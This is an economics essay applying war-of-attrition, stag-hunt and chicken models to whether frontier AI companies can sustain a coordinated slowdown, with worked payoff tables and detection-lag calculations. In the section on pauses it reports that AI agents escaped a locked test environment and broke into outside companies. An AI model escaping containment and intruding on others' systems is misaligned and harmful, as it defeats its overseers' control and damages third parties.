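# Can coordinated slowdowns hold when frontier AI competition is a war of attrition?

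## What exit, slowdown and attrition mean in frontier AI

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which each side suffers losses while it stays in and gains if the other leaves first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974, and economists later used it to study declining industries, where each firm hopes that another will close. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, draws on the idea to model AI rivals whose technology grows more dangerous as it advances.

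Frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most advanced AI models. In September 2026 the four biggest endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of such companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally. The question is whether they could slow down together, and whether an agreement to do so would last.

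### What a frontier company does, and what it would lose by leaving

The frontier is the capability of the most advanced model that any company has built. A frontier AI company trains large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, and sells access to them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides such a company's work into three uses of computing power, or compute: serving customers, making models more capable, and making them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so a company that trains a bigger model has less compute left to serve customers.

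A frontier AI company can't rely on one good model for a decade, because any lead is temporary. More data and compute have reliably produced better models, which is why, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), spending on new ones has grown exponentially. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, acknowledged in its October 2026 prospectus (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public) that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company also admitted that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly and that some of its own computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

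Such a company can report a loss even when the models it sells are profitable. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion the next year, when it also spends $10 billion on the successor. The books show a loss of $8 billion for that year, although the first model earned twice its cost. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026) explains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument. The argument holds only if customers keep paying for each improvement.

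A company that stopped building new models would eliminate its largest expense and could still earn something from the models it had. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* put the margin on OpenAI's GPT-5, after the cost of compute, at about 30%. That income would probably not last, because free models with similar abilities shorten the time a company can charge a high price for an older one.

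Exit here means that a company permanently stops developing frontier models, even if it keeps selling older ones. Customers who want the best model would gradually move to a rival. Researchers could follow them, since labs already compete for staff with what *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls "ever-growing pay packages". Investors have paid for future growth, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit motives and planned share sales among the obstacles to a slowdown, which the companies could in theory begin at any time.

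A company that exits would also lose its influence over how the technology turns out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. The argument is suspiciously convenient, since every company can make it about every other. But leaders who believe it have a reason to stay that no payment to shareholders would remove, because they would still have to live with whatever their rivals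 built.

### Four arrangements short of an open race

A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable models. OpenAI unilaterally paused its model training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

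A capability cap is an agreed ceiling on how capable a model may be. Capability is hard to measure, so the parties may limit a proxy instead, for example by each promising never to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A cap stops the leader first and lets the other companies continue until they reach the ceiling, which makes it more attractive to them than a pause that stops everyone where they are.

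Pacing means developing no faster than safety work advances. As Amodei describes it, companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He is explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training." *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formalizes the idea. Each firm picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed between the two. Firms that pace move along the threshold at its speed and run no risk of disaster. For example, if safety researchers could vouch for one new generation of models a year, companies able to build two would build only one.

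In an exit-and-merge, some rivals stop competing and either join those that remain or take payment from them. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a one-sided version. The company was worried about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first.

A safety agreement need not be any of the four. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits them to controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

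Whatever its form, an agreement is stable if no party gains by breaking it, given what the others would detect and how they would respond. Suppose secret training is worth $2 billion a month to a party that cheats, and the others go back to racing once they find out, which costs the cheater $10 billion. If discovery takes three months, the cheater gains $6 billion and loses $10 billion, so the agreement is stable. If discovery takes six months, the gain rises to $12 billion, which exceeds the penalty, and the agreement is no longer stable.

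A set of plans is stable, or an equilibrium, when no party gains by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one, since all-out racing can also be an equilibrium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both equilibria over a middle range of danger, so two firms could settle into either.

### Two contests at once

In the commercial contest, the first company to run out of money loses. Staying in costs cash, and the survivor gains the rival's customers as soon as the rival is gone. Defeat hurts the losing company, its staff and its backers.

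The other contest is over who stops first for safety. Staying in it carries a growing risk of disaster for everyone, including the company that stays. People use the word "existential" about both contests, but with different meanings. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who heads the company Mill, used it for the risk to a business's survival when business customers switch to cheaper models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

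A single exit does much less in the safety contest than in the commercial one. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the leader's technology, so a follower that stops does not reduce it, and a leader that stops helps only if the follower does not overtake it. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger, but when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way. Each rival still goes too fast because it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds.

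The contests also interfere with each other. A company that pauses for safety still owes its minimum payments for computing, so pausing uses up money it needs for the commercial contest. Bankruptcy takes a company out of both contests, but the survivors can keep advancing the frontier, and having the most cash doesn't make a survivor careful. However, Gan finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, so commercial failures might slow the remaining labs somewhat.

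### Prisoner's dilemma, coordination game or chicken

Whether two companies could agree to stop depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both stop, both go on, only it stops, or only its rival stops. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives this ranking from a few quantities. In an illustration with round numbers, winning the race with a safe AI is worth 100, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −100, and a disaster is worth −900 to each company. Both get 0 if neither builds. If both go on, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gains and losses cancel and only the risk of disaster counts.

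In the first case, the risk of disaster is 5% whether one company continues or both do. A company that continues alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A goes on** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

A and B each do better by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue and end at −45 each, though both would have preferred 0. A promise to stop is worthless here unless breaking it brings a penalty that the table doesn't include.

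Now raise the risk to 25%.

| Coordination game | B stops | B goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −300, −150 |
| **A goes on** | −150, −300 | −225, −225 |

A prefers to stop if B stops, because a victory this dangerous is worth less to A than no race, but A prefers to continue if B continues. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable by Rousseau that Fortune (2026) retells in a commentary on AI. In the parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Both stopping and both continuing are equilibria, and the parties lack assurance about what the other will do.

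For the third game, suppose that haste creates much of the danger, so that the risk is 5% when one company continues and 25% when both do. The essay does not assume this, but it is plausible because total risk rises as more labs join the race in the cases Gan calculates.

| Chicken | B stops | B goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A goes on** | 50, −140 | −225, −225 |

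Each company now wants to continue if its rival will give way, but would rather give way than have both keep racing. Each therefore has a reason to look as if it will never stop.

If the risk of disaster is the same with one racer or two, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when continuing alone has an expected value of zero. This happens at a risk of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. If W is 100 and D is 900, the threshold is 10%. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which by this arithmetic makes the race a coordination game. But the threshold depends entirely on the ratio of W to D. One commenter on the essay objected that winning could be as good as a disaster would be bad, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

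Writers on the AI race disagree over which payoff table applies. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* calls it a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same label for the labs. In *Racing to Ruin*, the answer depends on the danger. At low risk, each firm develops AI regardless of what its rival does, and at high risk, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would support pausing if all his rivals were certain to do the same. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. That fits a coordination game, but it doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides also prefer a joint stop to a joint race. To distinguish the two, we would need to see what a company did once it was certain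 that the others had stopped.

### Outlasting a rival or arriving first

In the tables, each company chooses once, but real companies can stop on any day, and waiting costs money. A game of chicken played out over time is a war of attrition. Suppose two companies each lose $1 billion a month, and the market is worth $12 billion to whichever remains. If one quits after five months, it has lost $5 billion, and the other has made $7 billion after its own losses. The company that quit would have done better to leave on the first day or to hold on until its rival quit. If the contest lasts twelve months, even the winner gains nothing. Each company does better if the other stops first, and how long each holds out depends on the size of the prize and the monthly cost of waiting.

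A delay in learning that a rival has stopped can turn a coordination game into something like a war of attrition. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that see each other's decisions immediately can stop together, because each knows that the other will follow. When a stop takes time to discover, "each firm would like to stop second" and waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped. Even if both want to stop, they continue for longer than they would with better information.

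In a race, the prize goes to whoever reaches the finishing line first. Spending moves a company closer to that line, whereas in a war of attrition it only lets the company stay in longer. A company with no hope of catching up should leave a race early, but in a war of attrition a company that is behind can still win if it has enough money to outlast its rivals.

Some features of frontier AI resemble a war of attrition. Companies must pay to develop each new generation of models, no lead has lasted long, and a rival's exit would free up customers. In the safety contest, the first company to stop gives up its position while the danger continues.

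Other features look like a race. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If this speedup compounds, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing. In Gan's model, the same compute yields research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize. Anthropic seems to see its own position this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further and warned that being months behind could mean being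 behind for good.

It is unclear whether any such finishing line exists, or whether a company would know it had crossed one. If competitors copy each advance within months, companies have to keep winning back first place, and the contest is again one of endurance. In a war of attrition, an agreement must solve the problem of who stops first by having everyone stop at once and letting each company quickly confirm that the others have. Near a finishing line, a company might break an agreement even if it expected its rivals to notice within weeks, because a few weeks could be enough to cross the line.

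## How long rivals hold out when leaving is costly

In the standard model, two companies each pay c per year to stay in. When one leaves, it gets L and the survivor gets a larger amount, W. In an example from *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022), firms leave by liquidating their assets, so L could be what those assets sell for. Each company knows all the figures, including its rival's, and decides only when to leave. The model includes no threat to both companies at once, so it describes the commercial contest. Maynard Smith's original version concerned conflicts between animals. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) extended it to unequal players and worked out all its equilibria in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*.

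A company can't plan to leave on a date that its rival can predict. If B knew that A would leave after three years, B would wait. A would then pay for three years and lose anyway, so it would do better to leave today. If both companies fight, each must therefore leave at a moment the other can't foresee. A rival can know at most the concession rate, the chance per year that a company gives up, given that it hasn't done so yet.

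Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives this rate from a single comparison. Call A's concession rate h, and let B consider staying a moment longer. Staying costs B c per year. It also gives B a chance of h per year that A quits, in which case B gets W instead of L. If A gave up so often that the expected gain exceeded the cost, B would always stay. If A gave up too rarely, B would leave immediately. B is willing to leave at an unpredictable moment only if the two are equal:

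h × (W − L) = c, so h = c/(W − L).

By the same reasoning, B also concedes at rate h. Either company may concede first, so the first concession arrives at a rate of 2h, and the mean wait is 1/(2h), which equals (W − L)/(2c).

Each company's expected payoff is only L. It could get L by leaving on the first day, and leaving on any later day gives it the same expected payoff, so fighting adds nothing on average. Each company wins half the time, which is worth (W + L)/2, and spends an average of (W − L)/2 on the fight, which leaves L. Together, the two spend an average of W − L, the amount that winning adds over losing.

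### Why a costly exit prolongs the fight

Suppose staying in the race costs each company $10 billion a year (c) and winning is worth $100 billion (W). If a company that leaves can still sell itself for $60 billion, outlasting the rival is worth an extra $40 billion. Each company then gives up at a rate of 10/40, or 25% a year, and the first exit comes after two years on average. Now suppose leaving instead puts a company $20 billion in debt, perhaps because it still owes payments for computing it no longer needs. The extra value of winning rises to $120 billion, and the average wait for the first exit rises to six years.

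| Amounts in $ billions | L = 60 | L = −20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concession rate of each company | 25% a year | 8.3% a year |
| Mean time to the first exit | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chance that both are still in after ten years | 0.7% | 19% |
| Expected payoff of each company | 60 | −20 |
| Joint gain if one left on the first day | 40 | 120 |

Fear of exit prolongs the fight because it widens the gap between winning and losing. A company with more to lose will keep spending even if its rival is less likely to quit in any given year. The concession rate, or the chance that a company quits in a given year, stays constant over time. A company can't recover the $50 billion it has spent by the end of year five, so it faces the same choice then as on the first day.

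The last row of the table shows that the same fear makes a settlement more valuable. With L at −20, the companies would save $120 billion between them if one left immediately. But the survivor would keep all of that saving, and the company that left would still lose $20 billion. Each could end up with $40 billion if the survivor paid the other $60 billion to leave, but the model doesn't allow such payments.

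The example ignores interest, which Levin includes by counting what a company gains or loses by postponing L. At 5% interest, waiting costs a company that would gain $60 billion by leaving another $3 billion a year, while a company that would lose $20 billion by leaving saves $1 billion a year by waiting. The mean waits become about 1.5 and 6.7 years, so interest widens the gap between them.

If a joint slowdown halved each company's costs and left W and L unchanged, the mean wait in the commercial contest would double, to four years in the first case and twelve in the second. Total spending would stay the same, because the companies would spend half as much per year for twice as long. The slowdown would therefore allow more time for safety work, but it wouldn't make the contest less wasteful for investors.

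### When one side leaves at once

The model also has equilibria with no fight. If B expects A never to leave, B's best choice is to leave on the first day, and A's best choice is to stay. In the first example, A then gets $100 billion, B gets $60 billion, and neither wastes anything. But A leaving on the first day and B staying is equally an equilibrium.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson also found a continuum of equilibria in between. In these, one company may leave at the very start with some probability, and if it stays, both follow the concession rates above. Only one company can have a chance of leaving at the start, because a company that thinks its rival might do so gains by waiting an instant to see. Since that probability can take any value, the outcome in the model can range from no fight at all to one that uses up the whole prize.

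Which of these outcomes occurs depends on which company both expect to leave. The company that stays doesn't have to prove that it would fight forever, because its rival leaves before the threat is carried out. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, regards this untested threat as an unfortunate feature of the classic model. But it means that any event, such as a big funding round or a coin toss, can settle the contest if it makes both companies expect the same one to leave. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, points out that players could avoid a long fight by watching one round of an irrelevant game and having its loser surrender.

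If the companies are unequal and both fight, the stronger one is more likely to lose. In Levin's example, staying in costs each player 1 per unit of time, and winning is worth 5 to the first player and 10 to the second. The second player gives up at twice the rate of the first and wins only a third of the time, because each player has to give up at a rate that keeps the other willing to wait, and that rate depends on the other's prize. Gieczewski calls this prediction implausible, and Levin suggests it may be more realistic for the player with less to gain to leave immediately.

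If both companies know that B will run out of cash first, B should leave before spending anything, because it knows it will lose. An incumbent that everyone knows can raise more money should therefore win without a fight. If its rivals fight anyway, in this theory they must be unsure of something or hope that conditions will change.

### When companies don't know each other's costs

In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. Firms with high costs leave early, so the longer a rival stays, the more likely its costs are low. The waiting firm therefore grows more pessimistic, and it leaves when the chance that its rival will quit soon no longer justifies another month's spending. Only the ratio of prize to cost matters, so a firm with low costs behaves like one with a large prize.

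In Levin's version of the model, how long companies hold out can vary widely. Suppose that staying in costs $10 billion a year and that each company knows only its own gain from winning, W − L, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 billion. If both companies follow the same rule, one that stands to gain $50 billion will leave after 1.9 years if its rival is still in, while one that stands to gain $90 billion will hold out for 14 years. The average fight lasts only 1.7 years because it ends when the company with less to gain leaves. On average, the companies spend about $33 billion between them, and each ends up about $17 billion better off than if it had left immediately. Private information therefore lets them keep part of the gain from winning, whereas in the classic model they spend all of it on the fight, on average.

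The war of attrition model doesn't determine who wins. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) described families of equilibria in which one side is more aggressive than the other only because both expect it. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) gives an example in which one player waits nine times as long as an opponent with the same prize.

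Fudenberg and Tirole obtained a single equilibrium by assuming that each firm might have costs so low that it would never want to leave. A weak firm then can't safely threaten to fight forever, because its rival might really never leave. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that this assumption yields a single equilibrium only if the possible prizes have an upper limit. A contest in which companies can't rule out an arbitrarily large prize could still have many equilibria.

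When the theory selects a single equilibrium, the outcome depends heavily on how strong each side appears. In Myatt's 2005 model, the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits at the start, even if it values the prize more. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) finds that small differences in perceived strength are enough to end the war quickly. Perceived strength depends on the upper tail of beliefs, meaning how likely it seems that a company places an extremely high value on winning. Greater uncertainty about a company therefore tends to make it look stronger. An incumbent gains from a huge funding round partly because rivals can no longer dismiss the possibility that it will keep spending for a decade.

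Companies with less money have a reason to hide it. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* models players who don't know the size of each other's budgets. Players with more resources always fight, and players with fewer resources also fight until their money is gone, hoping to be mistaken for richer ones. Unequal resources often lead to even more unequal results. Frontier AI companies' budgets are even harder to judge because they raise money repeatedly, so a rival would have to estimate how much more their investors would supply.

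### A reputation for never giving up

A stubborn rival is a competitor that will never stop, whatever the others do. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that an established chain store facing a series of challengers can gain a reputation for toughness if there is a small amount of doubt about players' payoffs. Earlier analyses of that game, which had no such doubt, left no room for such a reputation. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion about price wars. Fighting an early entrant may be rational even if it loses money, because it deters later ones.

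*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) works out what happens when both sides can build such a reputation. Suppose that in the first example above, with L at $60 billion, each company has a 5% chance of being stubborn. An ordinary company can pretend to be stubborn by staying in. It still gives up at 25% a year, so the longer a company lasts, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Its rival's estimate of that chance rises from 5% to 17% after five years and 61% after ten. After twelve years every ordinary company has left, and any that remain will never leave.

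Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If A's got there first, an ordinary B would see that it had no hope and leave at once. A would anticipate this and refuse to give up shortly before, which contradicts the constant concession rate. So a company whose reputation would grow too slowly has to leave at the very start with some probability. If it doesn't leave, its survival makes it look more stubborn, and this puts it level with its rival. Levin gives the probability that the weaker company, B, leaves at the start as

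1 − z_B × z_A^(−k_A/k_B),

where z is a company's chance of being stubborn and k is its yearly cost divided by its gain from winning. Each row of the next table changes one thing about two otherwise identical companies.

| Change to the example | Chance that B leaves at the start |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| B's chance of being stubborn is 1% instead of 5% | 80% |
| A pays $5 billion a year to stay in instead of $10 billion | 78% |
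| A would get −$20 billion from leaving instead of $60 billion | 86% |

The third row is the closest to an incumbent with better access to money. If cheap capital halves the incumbent's cost of staying in, its rival will probably leave immediately. The last row shows that fear of exit gives a company an advantage over a rival that doesn't share it. If both fear exit equally, neither has an advantage and the fight lasts longer. Gieczewski also notes that if one player has even a tiny chance of being stubborn and the other has none, the second must surrender immediately.

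Abreu and Gul developed their theory for bargaining, so it also applies to merger talks. Two companies might each demand 60% of the combined business and wait for the other to accept 40%. A company that demands less is in a stronger position, because its rival gives up less by accepting. Delay disappears as the chance that either company is stubborn shrinks to zero.

A reputation for never quitting could make a joint slowdown harder. A company wins the commercial contest by convincing rivals that it will never leave, but an agreement to stop for safety works only if they believe that it will stop. The company could try to be stubborn about market share and flexible about safety, but its rivals would see it keep training new models either way.

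### When fortunes change during the fight

In all these models, costs and prizes stay the same throughout the contest. In Gieczewski's model, by contrast, a publicly visible state, such as market share, changes at random, raising one side's costs as it lowers the other's. Each side surrenders when conditions become bad enough for it, and in between both strictly prefer to continue. In his example, two ride-sharing companies keep fighting a price war because neither knows how its market share will move or how much capital it will be able to raise, and either might get lucky.

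This changes several of the classic results. There is only one equilibrium, and the company with the larger prize or lower costs is more likely to win. If the sides are evenly matched, with no discounting and slowly changing conditions, the fight consumes only half of the prize on average, and each side can expect a quarter of the prize on top of L. In the two examples above, each company would then expect $70 billion in the first and $10 billion in the second, instead of $60 billion and −$20 billion. The mean waits would fall to one year and three years, so a costly exit would still triple the length of the fight. Gieczewski proves more generally that raising both prizes in proportion makes the sides tolerate worse conditions before giving up, as long as conditions don't tend to drift toward either side.

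The timing of exits could show which theory fits an industry better. Exits are most likely at the beginning if costs are constant or if rivals have reputations of the kind Abreu and Gul describe. In Gieczewski's model, almost no one leaves at first, because conditions take time to get bad enough. The kind of shock also affects whether the first to quit is predictable. A fall in demand for AI would hurt every company, and Gieczewski reports that in models where conditions affect both sides equally, everyone knows in advance who will quit first. A breakthrough at one lab helps that lab and hurts its rival, so either side could leave.

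The theories also differ on the effect of financial disclosure. Gieczewski argues that credible financial statements could transform or immediately end a price war based on reputation, but would have no effect on one based on shared uncertainty about the future. Anthropic's prospectus revealed its finances to its rivals. If they had been holding out mainly because they didn't know how long Anthropic could last, the prospectus should have made some of them reconsider. Better disclosure won't help much if every company already knows the figures and expects the next model to improve its position.

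A company can also give up part of the market and keep fighting for the rest. Gieczewski finds that this helps the company only if it weakens the rival's motive to fight by more than it weakens the company's own, so it never works when the prize is only money. For example, a company that mainly wanted business customers might gain by leaving the consumer chatbot market to a rival that cared mostly about it.

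### More than two companies

In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) studied contests in which the market has room for a fixed number of companies. If companies stop paying the costs of competing as soon as they leave, all but one of the surplus companies leave immediately. For example, if eight AI labs compete for three places, four leave at once, and the remaining four hold out until one of them gives up. The companies with the least to gain leave first, even though each knows only the value of its own prize.

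Levin explains why the field thins so quickly. A company that won't be among the last four will realize this shortly before its turn to leave, because too many others would have to quit in the time left. It then has no reason to wait, so it leaves earlier. But with an earlier exit, it also knows sooner that it can't win, and the same argument repeats all the way back to the start.

The last stage, when only one more company has to quit, can be slow. With four equal companies and three places, each company wins if any of the other three quits, so each gives up only a third as often as it would against a single rival. If staying in costs each company $10 billion a year and surviving is worth an extra $40 billion, the mean wait is three years, compared with two years for two companies and one place. An incumbent with plenty of money would soon outlast the smallest labs, but could still spend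 years competing with rivals about as strong as itself.

The result changes if companies keep suffering losses after they give up. Klemperer and Bulow's example is a dispute over a technical standard, in which all firms, even those that have abandoned their own proposal, suffer losses until the industry picks one. Leaving early saves a firm nothing unless it shortens the dispute, and each firm's exit time doesn't depend on the number of surplus firms or on what the others do. A company that stops for safety is partly in the same position, because it remains exposed to any disaster its rivals cause. It gains less by leaving early than a company that leaves only to save money, so companies may leave the safety contest much more slowly than the commercial one.

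## Models in which stopping is final and going on risks disaster

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the risk of a disaster to the war of attrition. The disaster would ruin both companies, and it can still happen after one of them has left. At the World Economic Forum, Amodei agreed that he would prefer a joint pause but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh ask why such an agreement should be hard if both sides want to stop.

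The model has two companies that start at the same level and improve their technology at the same fixed speed. Each decides only when to stop. Stopping is final because rebuilding the teams and infrastructure could cost too much. A company that stops still earns from the technology it has. Each company's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does.

A disaster can strike while either company continues, and it cuts both companies' profits to zero forever. The hazard rate depends only on the leader's technology and stays level or rises as that technology advances. The danger ends once both companies have stopped. This assumption fits a world in which an unknown level of technology triggers the disaster, so only new advances are risky.

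### How far the race goes when each company sees the other stop

A company deciding whether to continue for another month weighs the permanent increase in profit from that month's progress against the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything it expects to earn. If the progress would raise profit by 4%, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster that month is below 4%.

How much a company gains from progress depends on where its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh use two benchmarks. The first is where a monopolist, a company whose rival never got started, would stop. The second is where a company level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would never improve again. This belief is too optimistic while the rival is still racing, so the company goes further than it should. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational,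 the frontier always ends up between these two points.

The proof of the upper limit works backward from the end of the race. Suppose the companies have reached the second benchmark and B has already stopped. Even with B standing still, the danger outweighs A's gain from continuing, so A stops immediately. Now suppose both are still active at that point. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop too, for the same reason, which ends the danger. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B makes no further progress, and A would rather stop even then. Neither company therefore goes past the benchmark.

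The same argument works for any number of companies. The first company to stop knows that the others will see it stop, each later company knows the same about those still going, and the last company prefers to stop. The argument fails if any of these conditions does not hold, for example if the last company might not stop.

The lower limit holds because, under Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a stronger rival never reduces the percentage gain from a company's own progress, the last company still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The companies also can't stop together before the monopolist's point, because each would do better to let the other stop and then continue alone for a while.

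Waiting until the upper limit to stop can still be very dangerous. With one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh plot, and with their unit of time taken as a year, progress raises each company's profit at a rate of 80% a year when the two companies are level, with 30 points coming from a more valuable product and 50 from winning the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about 40% a year. A monopolist would stop after 1.9 years, when it would already have 87% of the market and few customers left to win. The two rivals continue for 3.5 years and stop together, when the hazard has reached 0.8 a year. By then there is a 78% chance that a disaster has already happened. If market shares were fixed, both limits would fall at about one year and the chance would be 22%, so competition for customers accounts for most of the risk in this example, even though each company sees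 the other perfectly.

Fudenberg and Koh show that the companies always either both stop at the upper limit or stop at different times before it. The second outcome can occur if technology has a strong enough effect on market share. One company stops early and gives up most of the market, but the danger ends earlier because its rival soon has little left to gain and also stops before the limit.

### When news of a stop arrives late

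In the second version of the model, when a company stops, its rival learns of it only after a random detection lag. News of the stop arrives at a rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a company that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived.

For this version Fudenberg and Koh work out an example in which every rate is constant.

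| Symbol | Meaning | Value, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | Rate at which a company discounts future profit | 0.1 |
| λ | Hazard of disaster while either company continues | 1 |
| α | Rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit | 0.5 |
| β | Rate at which its rival's progress lowers its profit | 0.25 |

The hazard λ is greater than α, so each company already wants to stop if the other does. The values violate Fudenberg and Koh's condition that r should exceed α − β, but this doesn't matter here because the risk of disaster keeps every payoff finite.

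The race value is what a company expects to earn if both race forever. An income that starts at 1 a year and shrinks at a rate of x a year is worth 1/x today. During the race, the present value of expected profit shrinks because of discounting (r), the danger (λ) and the rival's progress (β), and grows because of the company's own progress (α). The race value is therefore

V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 = 1.18,

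measured in years of current profit.

The stop value is what a company expects to earn if it stops first while its rival races on until the news arrives. The company no longer has the growth α, but it still faces r, λ and β. When the rival learns of the stop, it stops too, and from then on the first company has a safe income worth 1/r times its yearly profit at that moment. Since the news arrives at rate ω,

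V_S = (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

Stopping first is better than racing forever if V_S is greater than V_R. The two are equal when

(1 + ω/r)(r + λ − α + β) = r + λ + β + ω.

Multiplying out the left side and canceling what appears on both sides leaves ω(λ − α + β)/r = α, so the threshold detection rate is

ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

A company is therefore willing to stop first if its rival would notice within 15 years on average.

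| What the companies do | Value in years of current profit |
| --- | --- |
| One stops, and its rival never notices | 0.74 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| One stops, and its rival notices after 15 years on average | 1.18 |
| One stops, and its rival notices after a year on average | 4.68 |
| One stops, and its rival notices after a month on average | 9.06 |
| Both stop today | 10 |

The threshold is so lenient because racing forever is worth very little. At a hazard of 1 a year, the disaster comes after a year on average, so even a small chance of a safe income is better. Detection can be slower if the company is more patient, because it then puts more weight on that income. Detection must be faster if the technology is less dangerous, but the difference is modest here. With a hazard of 0.55, just above α, the threshold would be six years.

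If detection is slower than the threshold, racing forever is an equilibrium. Suppose each company expects the other to race until it learns that its rival has stopped. Stopping first would leave a company with an aging product and nearly the same danger for a long time, so neither stops, and both expectations prove correct. This is the worst equilibrium, but both companies stopping immediately is also one, because a company that expects its rival to stop today prefers to stop today too.

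If detection is faster than the threshold, at least one company stops in finite time in every equilibrium of this example, and the other stops when it finds out. But each would still rather stop second, because the second company keeps improving its product until it learns that the first has stopped, and so ends up with the better product. With an average lag of a month, stopping second is worth 9.60 and stopping first 9.06, a difference of about six months' profit. Each company therefore has a reason to wait, as in the classic war of attrition.

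The war is short because this prize is small compared with what each company loses by fighting for it. While both continue, each loses expected value equal to 7.5 years' profit per year, which uses up the prize in about 26 days. Halving the lag roughly halves the prize but doesn't change how fast the companies lose value, so they give up about twice as fast. The expected time they race past the safe-to-stop point is therefore at most proportional to the average lag.

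Fudenberg and Koh prove a weaker guarantee for more general patterns of profit and danger. In this example, the guarantee requires an average lag of less than about 20 days. Even with a lag of a week, it limits the expected overshoot to five months, which would allow up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. The true overshoot is probably much shorter, because the formula covers every equilibrium and a wide range of cases.

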